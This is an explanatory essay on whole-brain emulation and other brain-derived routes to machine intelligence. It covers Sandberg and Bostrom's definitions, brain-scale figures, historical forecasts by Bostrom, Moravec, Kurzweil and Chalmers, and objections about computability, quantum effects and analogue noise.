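# Whole-brain emulation and brain-derived routes to machine intelligence: the convergence argument and what it depends on

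## Brain emulation, brain simulation and brain-inspired AI

Whole-brain emulation (WBE) is the proposed reproduction of an entire brain on a computer, in enough detail that the copy works as the original does. It is the most literal of the brain-derived routes to machine intelligence, which all depend on knowledge of biological brains. Other routes include building hardware that works as a brain does and borrowing only the brain's ways of learning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the physicist Jeffrey Shainline and others have each argued for parts of a larger forecast, though none states all of it. The forecast is that advances in computing hardware, optical links, software and brain science will jointly yield human-level and then superhuman machine intelligence. "Convergence argument" is a label for this family of arguments, not any one author's term.

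### Neurons, synapses and the sizes of brains

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals through branching extensions (dendrites) and sends signals along a fibre (the axon) to other neurons at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical that raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. When that voltage crosses a threshold, a typical neuron fires a spike, an all-or-nothing electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and runs down the axon to the next synapses. But in the roundworm *C. elegans*, a standard laboratory animal, only a few neurons seem to fire spikes, and many of the rest probably use graded voltages, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field.

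Brains learn by strengthening, weakening, adding and removing synapses, a process called plasticity. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemicals that change the responses of many neurons at once instead of carrying one signal across one synapse.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which others, at the resolution of single synapses. Researchers make it from dead tissue, so it records where the contacts are but not the activity that passed through them. Modellers measure the computing power needed to run a brain model in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, the physician Max Schons, who led the survey, estimates that a simple digital neuron needs one to ten million operations per second.

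Five animals recur in this field. The figures below come from the survey's later web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | no figure yet | 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 0.04 mm³ |
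| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per mm³ | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | no figure yet | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

From worm to fly the neuron count grows about 500-fold, from fly to mouse another 500-fold, and from mouse to human about 1,200-fold. Brain volume, which a microscope has to cover, grows even faster. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts a mouse brain at about 10,000 times the size of a fly's. Neuron count alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, from the University of Warwick, describes a proposed scale that instead ranks brain models by the resolution and completeness of the measurements behind them.

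### Matching outputs and matching causes

Sandberg and Bostrom gave the standard definitions in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report that followed an Oxford workshop of neuroscientists and engineers. They took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by imitating its low-level functions. In their usage, a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

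A footnote makes this exact. Take a system with a state x that changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, under the influence of inputs I, and that produces outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the original if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state give the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The definition allows relabelling because a computer stores a voltage as a number. The dynamics are the same as long as each brain state has exactly one counterpart in the machine and the counterparts follow one another in the same order for the same reasons. This condition excludes a system that runs on different internal rules and resembles the original only because of its output stage G.

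Much depends on what "at a suitable level" means. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the steps of its processor, but ignores the currents in its transistors. Whole-brain emulation assumes that brains also have a level below which detail stops mattering, but this assumption is not part of its definition.

Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that the strict definition is too demanding for brains. Chaotic systems amplify tiny differences in their starting state, so two copies drift apart, and even a network of three neurons can be chaotic. But brains keep working despite their own noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which an emulation is good enough if its errors are smaller than that noise, because nobody could then tell its behaviour from something the original might have done.

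Other writers use the words differently. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) applies "emulator" to models that, in their simplest form, predict an animal's behaviour and neural activity from its past behaviour and activity. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, such a model may be only a simulation. Schons's own usage varies. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, he classes large language models as successful brain simulations, and he told the Allen Institute, for its article *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), that they are brain simulators "in a sense". In *Building Brains on a Computer*, however, he says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. That difference would show that they are not emulations, but they could still be simulations, which need only match results.

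### The diary example

Schons writes in his guide that language models excel at imitating a person when trained on enough of that person's writing. A model trained on someone's diary may therefore answer much as the writer would on matters the diary covers. If a friend asks about a memory the writer never wrote down, the model can produce a plausible answer from the diary's tone and from what people in general remember, but it contains no record of the event. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain one, provided that the scan had captured the synaptic changes that store the memory and the emulation used them properly.

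On a strict reading of the definition, the diary model is not even a simulation, because it and the writer answer the same question differently. It simulates the writer only on questions the diary happens to cover. We have some reason to expect a model that reproduces the causes of behaviour to behave correctly in situations nobody has recorded, and less reason to expect this of a model fitted to recorded behaviour. But a diary also holds indirect evidence (a lasting fear of dogs hints at a bite), and a fuller diary would close some of the gaps without copying any mechanism. The example therefore tests both how the model works and how much information it has about the person.

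Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *CloneMem*. They generated diaries, social media posts and emails covering one to three years in the lives of ten invented people. They then tested language models, equipped with search over these records, on 1,183 questions phrased as a close friend would ask them. Some of the questions had no answer in the records. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored about 0.83 out of 1 for answers that were true and specific to the person when the researchers gave it the relevant evidence directly. The best score was 0.74 when the evidence came from a search. The models often relied on generic storylines instead of using what the search had found.

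Both models in the experiment were small and are now old. Current ones would probably do better on everything the records contain, but greater skill would not supply facts that the records lack. The benchmark also cannot test whether an omitted memory could be recovered from a brain, because the people in it are invented and have no brains. For omitted facts, it can only check whether a model responds that it does not have the answer.

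### What counts as a minimal brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that covers approximately all the neurons of the brain, represents a diversity of cell types, and runs at the timescale of spikes. An accurate synapse-level connectome must constrain its wiring, and its neurons must be at least point neurons, which sum their inputs and fire at a threshold but have no spatial structure. In his guide, Schons sets a much higher standard for what he calls "biologically faithful brain emulation".

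| Feature | Minimal emulation (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Biologically faithful emulation (Schons) |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | accurate synaptic connectome | verified wiring diagram of all neurons |
| Cell types | diverse | diverse, including non-neural cells |
| Neuron model | point neuron or better | several electrically distinct compartments |
| Plasticity | not on the list | full growth and pruning of connections |
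| Neuromodulators | not on the list | interacting systems with feedback |
| Timescale | that of spikes | milliseconds |
| Body | not on the list | virtual body |

The meaning of "whole brain" has shifted between editions of the survey. The preprint of 2025 sets it at 90% of an animal's neurons. The current web edition asks for 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, and the executive summary that Schons posted in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* uses the same figures for recordings of brain activity. The change can decide cases. The best-known model of the fruit fly brain, from 2024, has a little over 127,000 neurons by the count in Schons's guide, or about 91% of the 140,000 in the table above. It would be a whole-brain model under the old threshold and fall just short under the new one. (His other essay credits the same model with all 140,000.)

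A model can meet every requirement on the list and still be inaccurate. The preprint describes its baseline as "necessary, but not sufficient" for a high-fidelity emulation, and defines faithfulness separately, as how closely the model's predictions match measurements from the animal. Two models with the same connectome can behave quite differently, because a map of contacts does not show how strong each synapse is or how quickly each neuron recovers after firing. Modellers have to fit those values to recordings from living animals, and Schons considers the shortage of such data the main reason why even small brains still lack good models. The word "faithful" in his stricter definition can mislead, because that definition is also a list of parts, and a model could include all of them with the wrong values.

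Models therefore have to be tested on what they do. The executive summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* calls for evaluations of neural activity prediction, behaviour in a body, and responses to controlled experimental disturbances. It leaves open which biological features a faithful model needs, including whether it needs neuromodulators and glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells). *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) also proposes using functional tests to decide which details to keep.

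Plasticity is the most important omission from the minimal list for forecasts of machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom rank degrees of success in emulation. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species, including its capacity to learn. An "individual" emulation also retains most of the memories and skills of one particular brain, as the diary example requires. The convergence argument needs only the species-generic kind, since any normal human intellect in a machine would serve. But a model with fixed synapses could qualify as a minimal emulation of a human brain and still be of little use as a mind, because it cannot learn as a human does.

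### Three routes from brains to machines

Copying a brain requires a great deal of detail but comparatively little theory. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of brain tissue is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. In their view, a copyist needs the first kind of knowledge, in the form of a complete database of the parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Intelligence would then emerge from the parts whether or not anyone understood how. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly divides the work into "scanning" and "functionalization". Scanning reads out the state of one particular brain, much as one might read the weights (the learned connection strengths) of an artificial neural network, while functionalization concerns how parts of that kind work. Sandberg and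 Bostrom grant that researchers still need some functional understanding to recognise which data matter and to test the result.

**Building hardware that works like a brain** requires knowing how the brain's components work in general, but not the details of any individual brain. Engineers call such devices neuromorphic because their circuits imitate features of neurons, such as spikes and memory placed beside processing. *Duplicating the Brain* describes some that go beyond ordinary electronics, including proposed chips that compute with ion concentration gradients and a hybrid synapse that Keene and colleagues made in 2020 by joining an organic device to living dopamine-releasing cells. The synapse's strength changed in response to the dopamine. Such parts can at most make a chip fast or energy-efficient. The designer must still decide how to wire it and what to run on it, either by loading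 a connectome, which depends on the copying route, or by training the chip, which depends on a learning method.

**Taking only the learning principles** from the brain doesn't require knowing the wiring of any actual brain, but it does require understanding what problem a circuit solves and by what rule its synapses change. People who want to copy a brain hope to do without that understanding. Aircraft designers similarly achieved flight without copying birds' feathers or flapping. Today's AI can be loosely traced to this approach, because artificial neural networks began as drastically simplified models of neurons. Schons thinks they have very little in common with actual brain tissue, and how much credit brain science deserves for their success is disputed.

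Progress on one route can also help the others. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists reverse-engineering evolution's solutions to hard computational problems as one use of brain models, and the Allen Institute suggests that emulation may lead to AI systems based on the functions of the human brain. If so, researchers might learn a principle useful for machine intelligence from an incomplete copy, or a copy of a much smaller brain, long before anyone could run a human brain on a computer.

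## The convergence argument and its premises

A partial copy of a brain might teach researchers something useful, but the convergence argument has a much stronger conclusion. Six premises lead to it:

1. Physical processes produce intelligence, and a computer can in principle reproduce them.
2. Some level of detail captures what matters about those processes and is coarse enough to work with.
3. Measurements of brains can supply either the structure to copy or the rules by which brains learn.
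4. Hardware will run the result at an affordable price.
5. A human-level system leads on to superintelligence, an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field.
6. A brain-derived route arrives before other routes to machine intelligence, or speeds them up.

Sandberg and Bostrom come closest to stating the technical premises together. They assume that brain activity is computable, or at least that any uncomputable part has no effect on behaviour. They also assume that a suitable level of detail exists, that researchers can model the parts accurately at that level, and that a realistic computer can run the model. Their workshop avoided the topic of the social and economic consequences of successful emulation.

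Writers often leave the sixth premise unstated. Without it, the other five could all be true and brain research could still make no difference, because an AI developed with no help from neuroscience might reach human level first. Sandberg and Bostrom mention this possibility only briefly, when they give the risk of AI overtaking emulation as one reason to estimate dates.

### Bostrom's forecast of 1998

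Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave the clearest early version of the argument. He outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He began with hardware, estimating that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second ("ops", roughly today's FLOP/s). The lower figure applies if programmers can replace groups of a thousand neurons with efficient shortcuts, and the higher one if they must simulate every neuron.

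The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about six doublings short of 10¹⁴ and sixteen short of 10¹⁷. Assuming a doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. At that rate, sixteen doublings give 2014 to 2022, slightly earlier than his range. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get exclusive use of such machines. He also doubted that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, had much predictive value beyond about 2012, and his dates for 10¹⁷ all fall after that.

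For the software, Bostrom proposed letting a machine learn as a child does, which would take the right learning rules, a suitable initial architecture and rich sensory input. He thought cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already supply the input. He also believed that neuroscientists were not far from knowing the brain's learning rules, of which there might be as few as two or three. He was more worried about the architecture, because the approach could prove unexpectedly hard if each mental function depended on its own complicated inborn wiring. However, he took the flexibility and uniformity of the cortex as evidence against such wiring.

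In 1997, Bostrom made what he called "a wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscience would have discovered basic principles that engineers could put into a computer "without necessarily modelling the brain in any biologically realistic way". He based this mainly on the pace of the previous fifteen years, since computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982. These dates therefore apply to a brain-inspired machine, not to whole-brain emulation.

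Bostrom added uploading, the emulation of a particular person's brain, to the argument only in a postscript of October 2005, where he connected it with progress in molecular nanotechnology. The same postscript described Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM that planned to build a detailed software replica of a cortical column of 10,000 neurons. He calculated that a whole human brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, some two hundred times his original upper estimate.

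### Moravec, Kurzweil and Chalmers

Bostrom took his lower hardware figure from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had been making such estimates since the 1970s. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 essay, Moravec estimated that computers fell short of the brain by a factor of one million. He argued that engineers could close the gap in ten years and achieve human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he traced how his expectations had shifted.

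| Time of estimate | Operations per second | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | in about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | unchanged | in about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | about 2030, in a $1,000 personal computer |

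Over a quarter of a century, Moravec's estimate of the computing power required grew a hundredfold, and his forecast date slipped by more than forty years. If computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, a hundredfold increase accounts for only seven to ten years of the delay. Most of the delay arose because he stopped counting on a vast public project and began waiting for cheap machines. Moravec (1998) explained this change in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade, but saw no reason to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he then expected in the 2020s. Forecasts based on the hardware premise can therefore shift by decades depending on what counts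 as "affordable".

Ray Kurzweil's dates have moved much less. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of that decade, he expected computers to pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. He repeated the main points in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). When O'Keefe (2013) asked him in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* how long a functioning artificial brain would take, he replied that he had consistently said 2029.

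The hardware part of this forecast was too optimistic about price. Kurzweil predicted in a 2008 article that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $700 graphics card released in 2020, performed about 3 × 10¹³ per second at ordinary precision, several hundred times fewer.

Kurzweil's case for the software has a different weakness. He argued that the resolution of brain scanning and the volume of brain data were doubling every year, and that working models followed closely behind the data. But *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a critical summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, points out that he never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress. Even if the data doubles every year, we can't predict when we will understand the brain unless we also know how much data that requires.

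Kurzweil's best-known prediction, a "singularity" in 2045, is based almost entirely on hardware projections. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends $10¹² a year on computing. The capacity added in one year would then be 10²⁶ computations per second, his estimate for all living human brains combined. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when the yearly addition would be a billion times greater. AI Impacts finds no clear reason for choosing a billion, since matching all of humanity every year might seem disruptive enough.

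The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument from emulation in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons that the human brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be an AI of at least human level. He concludes that, "absent defeaters", there will be such an AI before long. He supports the claim about capacity partly by noting that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes. This shows that emulation is possible in principle, but not that it would be practical.

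A writer on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), who had heard Chalmers present the argument, objected to its clause about defeaters. If a defeater is anything that might get in the way, the conclusion amounts to saying that AI will arrive unless something stops it. The published paper answers this objection by limiting defeaters to things that prevent intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. A brain too complicated to emulate would make Chalmers's premise about capacity false rather than count as a defeater, and critics can attack that premise directly.

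Chalmers makes the argument more rigorous partly by being less precise about time, since "before long" means within centuries. He thought most neuroscientists would find Kurzweil's dates too optimistic. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He also doubted that emulation alone leads to superintelligence, because making a copy of a human brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Some further method would be needed, perhaps with help from the emulations.

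### Copying without understanding, and understanding without copying

The main dispute within the argument is whether anyone must understand the brain first. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen thought Kurzweil had underestimated this part of the work. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen saw three possible sources for the software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. He thought such an understanding was unlikely by 2045 unless science sped up enormously. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

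Allen and his co-author Greaves did not think duplicating the brain would avoid the problem. In a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how all the parts work together. They called the resulting slowdown in progress a "complexity brake".

The comparison is a good objection to the idea that a connectome alone would suffice. A diagram of a bird leaves out the stiffness of its feathers and the speed of its muscles, much as a map of synapses leaves out their strengths. But someone who added those properties and the physics of air could simulate the flight without a theory of flight. Sandberg and Bostrom already ask for these kinds of properties in their local rules. They give the example of coherent oscillations, in which many neurons are active in rhythm.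 If the brain uses these to bind separate features into one concept, a correct model of the neurons and their connections will produce the oscillations, whether or not the modellers knew that they mattered.

The hard part is getting a correct model. Detailed brain models tend to have many adjustable values, as Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge, and modellers who don't know what a circuit is for will find it hard to tell which value is wrong. They may therefore need to understand the brain to finish an emulation, even if the finished emulation can run without that understanding.

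Understanding and computing power can also partly replace each other. Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels of detail, from whole mental functions down to quantum interactions between molecules. A model made of mental functions would need little computing power, but its builders would have to know what each function does and how. A model made of molecules would rest on well-understood mechanics but need an enormous amount of computing power. Most participants in their workshop expected success at a level between spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells, so they expected to need a good deal of both understanding and computing power.

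Bostrom's 1998 essay relies on understanding the brain without copying it, while Kurzweil relies on both understanding and copying. In his 2008 article, Kurzweil writes that researchers who scan a brain to understand it do not need to see every connection, because each region is highly redundant. Those who scan it to "download" it would have to map all the neurons, synapses and transmitter concentrations, but would need to understand only local processes. He treats the work of understanding as already under way and downloading as its natural extension, although a copy could fail because the scan missed some details, and a search for principles could fail for the unrelated reason that an important principle is still unknown. Nobody can count how many such principles remain. Sandberg and Bostrom see emulation's well-defined goal as an advantage over AI research, which in 2008 had no clear measure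 of its distance from success.

### How the premises combine

A route to machine intelligence succeeds only when everything it requires is in place, so it can't succeed before its slowest requirement is ready. Suppose emulation requires a workable level of detail, a good enough scan, accurate models of the parts, and affordable hardware, and each has a 70% chance of being ready by a certain year. If the four are independent, the chance that all are ready is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 70%, which is the maximum. The chance could fall below 24% if success in one requirement made failure in another more likely.

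In practice the requirements are correlated to some extent, partly because the level of detail affects nearly everything else. On the faster of two hardware trends that Sandberg and Bostrom used in 2008, a $1 million supercomputer could run a human brain from 2019 if it were modelled as a network of spiking neurons, but only from 2033 if the model included electrically distinct compartments. A coarser level would usually make scanning easier too. The technologies also develop in clusters. Better microscopes, for instance, create demand for better image processing. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that this works in both directions, because slow progress in one area reduces interest and funding in the others. The true figure for such an example is therefore probably above 24%, but nobody has the data to say how far above.

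It is risky to predict from hardware trends alone when brain-derived routes will produce machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom note that computers have a mass market and follow trends that forecasters can extrapolate. Some tasks specific to emulation, such as handling large amounts of brain tissue or working out a synapse's function from its image, are the hardest to forecast because they have few researchers and weak commercial incentives. Hardware trends give the earliest possible date for a route, but the actual date depends on whichever required task takes longest.

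People have disagreed about what the main bottleneck is. Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that computing power and money for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold back large-scale simulations. In 2010 Chalmers named software as the biggest bottleneck for AI in general, while Allen named the slow growth of understanding. More recently, Schons complained about the shortage of recordings from living animals, which is closer to Allen's view. The disagreement matters in practice because extra money can buy more microscopes and processors quite quickly but, as Sandberg and Bostrom observe, does less to close gaps in neuroscientific understanding.

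The odds are better across different routes, because only one has to succeed. Three independent routes with a 24% chance each would give about a 56% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.76³). But if all three depended on the same uncertain facts and always failed together, three would be no better than one. Shared causes thus improve the odds within a route but reduce the benefit of having several routes. The brain-derived routes all share the premise that a computer can reproduce whatever produces intelligence, and all would suffer if neuroscience stalled.

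The list of routes also includes some that need no knowledge of brains. Chalmers argues separately that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He leaves open whether they would do so by emulation, artificial evolution or machine learning. These additional routes make human-level AI more likely, but they don't support the claim that brain science will bring it about. If ordinary machine learning led to superintelligence first, a forecaster who had expected it to come from brain science would be wrong about the cause, even though the predicted outcome had occurred.

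### How the 1998 forecast has fared

Bostrom's headline date of 2033 has not yet come, and he never said that superintelligence would probably arrive by then. In a postscript of March 2008, he explained that he had chosen the phrase "the case for" deliberately and had not meant to deny that there was a case against. He put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. His intermediate forecasts were more definite, and we can now check them.

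**Hardware.** Supercomputers reached both of Bostrom's figures on time. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, within the window of 2004 to 2008 for the lower figure. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, passed the higher figure in June 2018, when it ran the standard supercomputer benchmark at about 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Speed had therefore doubled every 15 months on average since 1997, in the middle of Bostrom's range. Only a postscript he wrote in 2000 was too optimistic. It reported that IBM expected a machine of over 10¹⁵ around 2005, but it was 2008 when Roadrunner achieved 1.7 × 10¹⁵. These results confirm the trend in computing speed, but not the estimates of how much speed a brain requires.

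The neuroscience forecast failed on any reasonable reading, although "enough about the basic principles" is a vague target and one could argue about whether researchers had come near it by 2012. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that scientists knew little about the networks in the brains of even modestly complex organisms. Researchers had mapped the worm's nervous system by 1986, but two decades later they still lacked detailed measurements of its electrical behaviour. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for AI. Supercomputers had by then passed Bostrom's lower figure several times over, but nobody had a set of brain principles that would turn one into a human-level intelligence.

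Bostrom looked to the brain partly because he had a low opinion of backpropagation, then as now the usual way to train artificial neural networks. The method compares a network's output with the correct answer and works backwards through the network, adjusting each connection to reduce the error. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time rose dramatically with size. He also saw no way to supply detailed corrections outside a few specialised tasks. He thought Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger, might scale better.

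He was wrong about the scaling. In 2012, the year he had picked for neuroscience, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used backpropagation to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network with about 650,000 neurons and 60 million connection weights, on two graphics cards. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The problem of supplying corrections turned out to have a simple solution for language, because the training text already contains the next word that the model is learning to predict.

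Bostrom was right that large networks take enormous amounts of computation to train, but he treated this as a defect of backpropagation when the problem was largely a shortage of hardware. Elsewhere in the same essay, he did blame hardware for the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers were stuck at about a million operations per second. Had he applied that reasoning to backpropagation, he might have expected the faster hardware he forecast to make it practical. Developers did not have to wait for neuroscientists to find the brain's learning rules, which removed one of the original reasons for the premise that a brain-derived route would arrive first.

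## Can a brain be computed, and in how much detail

The convergence argument assumes that a computer can in principle reproduce the brain processes behind intelligence, and that some manageable level of detail captures what matters about them. Sandberg and Bostrom break these premises into eight assumptions. They class physicalism and multiple realizability as philosophical, brain-centredness as neuroscientific, and the other five as computational.

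| Assumption | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Everything, including the mind, depends on the physical | No experiment settles it |
| Multiple realizability | Different physical systems can have the same mental state | No test of behaviour settles it |
| Computability | A Turing machine (an idealised ordinary computer) could calculate everything in brain activity that affects behaviour | A human ability that no such machine could have |
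| Non-organicism | Modellers need to understand the parts and their interactions, not the whole | Accurate parts, correctly connected, that still do not behave like a brain |
| Scale separation | Below some level, finer detail stops mattering | Behaviour that depends on fine detail at every level |
| Component tractability | Researchers can model the parts accurately at that level | Parts whose responses nobody can predict |
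| Simulation tractability | A realistic computer can run the model | A necessary level of detail beyond any buildable computer |
| Brain-centredness | Accurate behaviour requires the brain and some of the body, not all of it | Behaviour that goes wrong unless the model covers the whole body |

The forecast does not depend on either philosophical assumption, physicalism or multiple realizability. Sandberg and Bostrom call physicalism convenient but unnecessary, because an emulation would also have a mind on some non-physicalist theories. Multiple realizability matters if we ask whether an emulation has experiences like ours, but in their view, an emulation that could do an ordinary human job requires no strong metaphysical assumption.

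Experiments could overturn the other six assumptions, but one failed emulation would not show which was false, since the scan might have missed something or the modellers might have chosen too coarse a level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that continual and otherwise unexplained failure would be some evidence against computability. This test is slow because supporters can always blame the scan. Smaller tests, such as modelling one piece of tissue at two levels of detail and comparing both models with recordings, are more useful.

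### Koene's replies

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop and founded the non-profit Carboncopies, went through the list in an interview with Muehlhauser. He accepted physicalism, on the understanding that the mind's functions can run on different materials. As evidence, he mentioned patients who recover an ability after brain damage because another part of the brain takes it over. Some functions evidently don't depend on one particular patch of tissue, but the tissue that takes over is also made of neurons, so the example is weak evidence that the mind's functions could run on silicon.

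Koene argued that no copy of anything is infinitely precise, and that a satisfactory copy doesn't need to be. Digital audio, for example, captures what listeners care about. He added that brains have ways of making their activity predictable, such as sending spikes in bursts and having redundant groups of neurons carry the same pattern.

On component tractability, Koene thought the signals mattered more than the components. An engineer examining an unknown electronic part records the voltages that go in and come out, and ignores the heat it gives off. Koene would likewise draw boxes around pieces of brain and fit a function that turns each box's inputs into its outputs, a method called system identification. He criticised the 2008 report for neglecting it. His example was Ted Berger's artificial hippocampus (a brain region important for memory), which models the timing and patterns of spikes.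 By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, such a model simulates the contents of each box and emulates the brain only at the level of the boxes. It also depends on choosing the right signals, because a function fitted only to spikes will give wrong outputs when a hormone also crosses the box's boundary.

Koene argued that simulation is tractable because the brain runs the mind's functions efficiently and engineers should be able to do the same. The brain proves that an efficient physical machine is possible, but not that a digital computer can be equally efficient. He was less definite about scale separation, answering "Yes-ish". He suspected that modellers would collect most data at one level and more detailed data in some places.

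He found it odd to list brain-centredness as a possible roadblock, because the boundary of an emulation is a choice. Sandberg and Bostrom give reasons to take it a little more seriously. People deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days, so an emulation needs some kind of body. The spinal cord also learns, so an emulated brain attached to a generic cord might spend months relearning how to move, as patients do in rehabilitation. But the human cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, so including it would add almost no work.

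The philosopher Corry Shores (2011) raises a more serious objection to non-organicism in *Misbehaving Machines*. Shores draws on Todd Feinberg's view that no layer of the brain stands above the others and that all of them work together at once. If so, Shores argues, programmers would have to understand the higher levels before they could program the lower ones. However, local rules can produce this kind of cooperation. Each neuron's rule takes in signals from thousands of others, which depend on thousands more, so neurons throughout the brain soon affect one another. The objection would succeed only if a neuron's behaviour depended on the state of the whole brain in some way that the signals reaching it did not carry.

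### Quantum effects

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no fixed set of rules can prove, and that their brains must therefore use physics that no computer can reproduce. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the brain computes in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells, and the two later combined their ideas. A common reply is that mathematicians make mistakes. Penrose's argument requires them to know that their own reasoning is consistent, which nobody knows.

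Penrose's claim is more radical than the claim that brains are quantum computers. An ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, given enough time and memory. Quantum computation in the brain could therefore make simulating it impractical, but only something like the new physics Penrose proposes could make the brain uncomputable.

Emulation could be intractable if the brain computes with quantum states in its microtubules. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain contains about 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each stored one quantum bit and all of them interacted, an ordinary computer would need around 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ bits, which is physically impossible. If they interacted only within each cell, the emulation would need 10¹¹ connected quantum computers of 130,000 quantum bits each. Scanning might be even harder, since quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum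 state.

Sandberg and Bostrom's main reply is that, beyond the quantum mechanics underlying chemistry, they know of no evidence for quantum effects in the brain and no mental ability that would require them. They also cite the physicist Max Tegmark, who calculated that contact with the surroundings would destroy a delicate quantum state in a neuron within 10⁻¹³ seconds, some ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect neural activity. Defenders of quantum theories of the mind answer that unknown mechanisms might protect the states. Sandberg and Bostrom rate it "very unlikely" that emulation will need quantum computation.

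### Analogue signals and noise

Another objection is that brains are analogue and computers are digital. A synapse's strength, a neuron's threshold and the interval between two spikes can take any value in a range, while a digital value can change only in steps. In theory, a machine that used infinitely precise values could calculate things that no Turing machine can.

Sandberg and Bostrom reply that noise makes such precision useless. If a computer stores a signal as an M-bit number, the ratio of signal to rounding error, in decibels, is about

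20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) ≈ 6M

Numerical precision is the easy part of computing a brain. Recordings of the electrical field in brain tissue commonly fluctuate by millivolts when neurons fire, over background noise of tens of microvolts. The signal is therefore at most about a hundred times larger than the noise (40 decibels), so seven bits would make the rounding error smaller than the noise. Rounding errors can accumulate over millions of computational steps, but computers routinely use numbers with 53 bits of precision.

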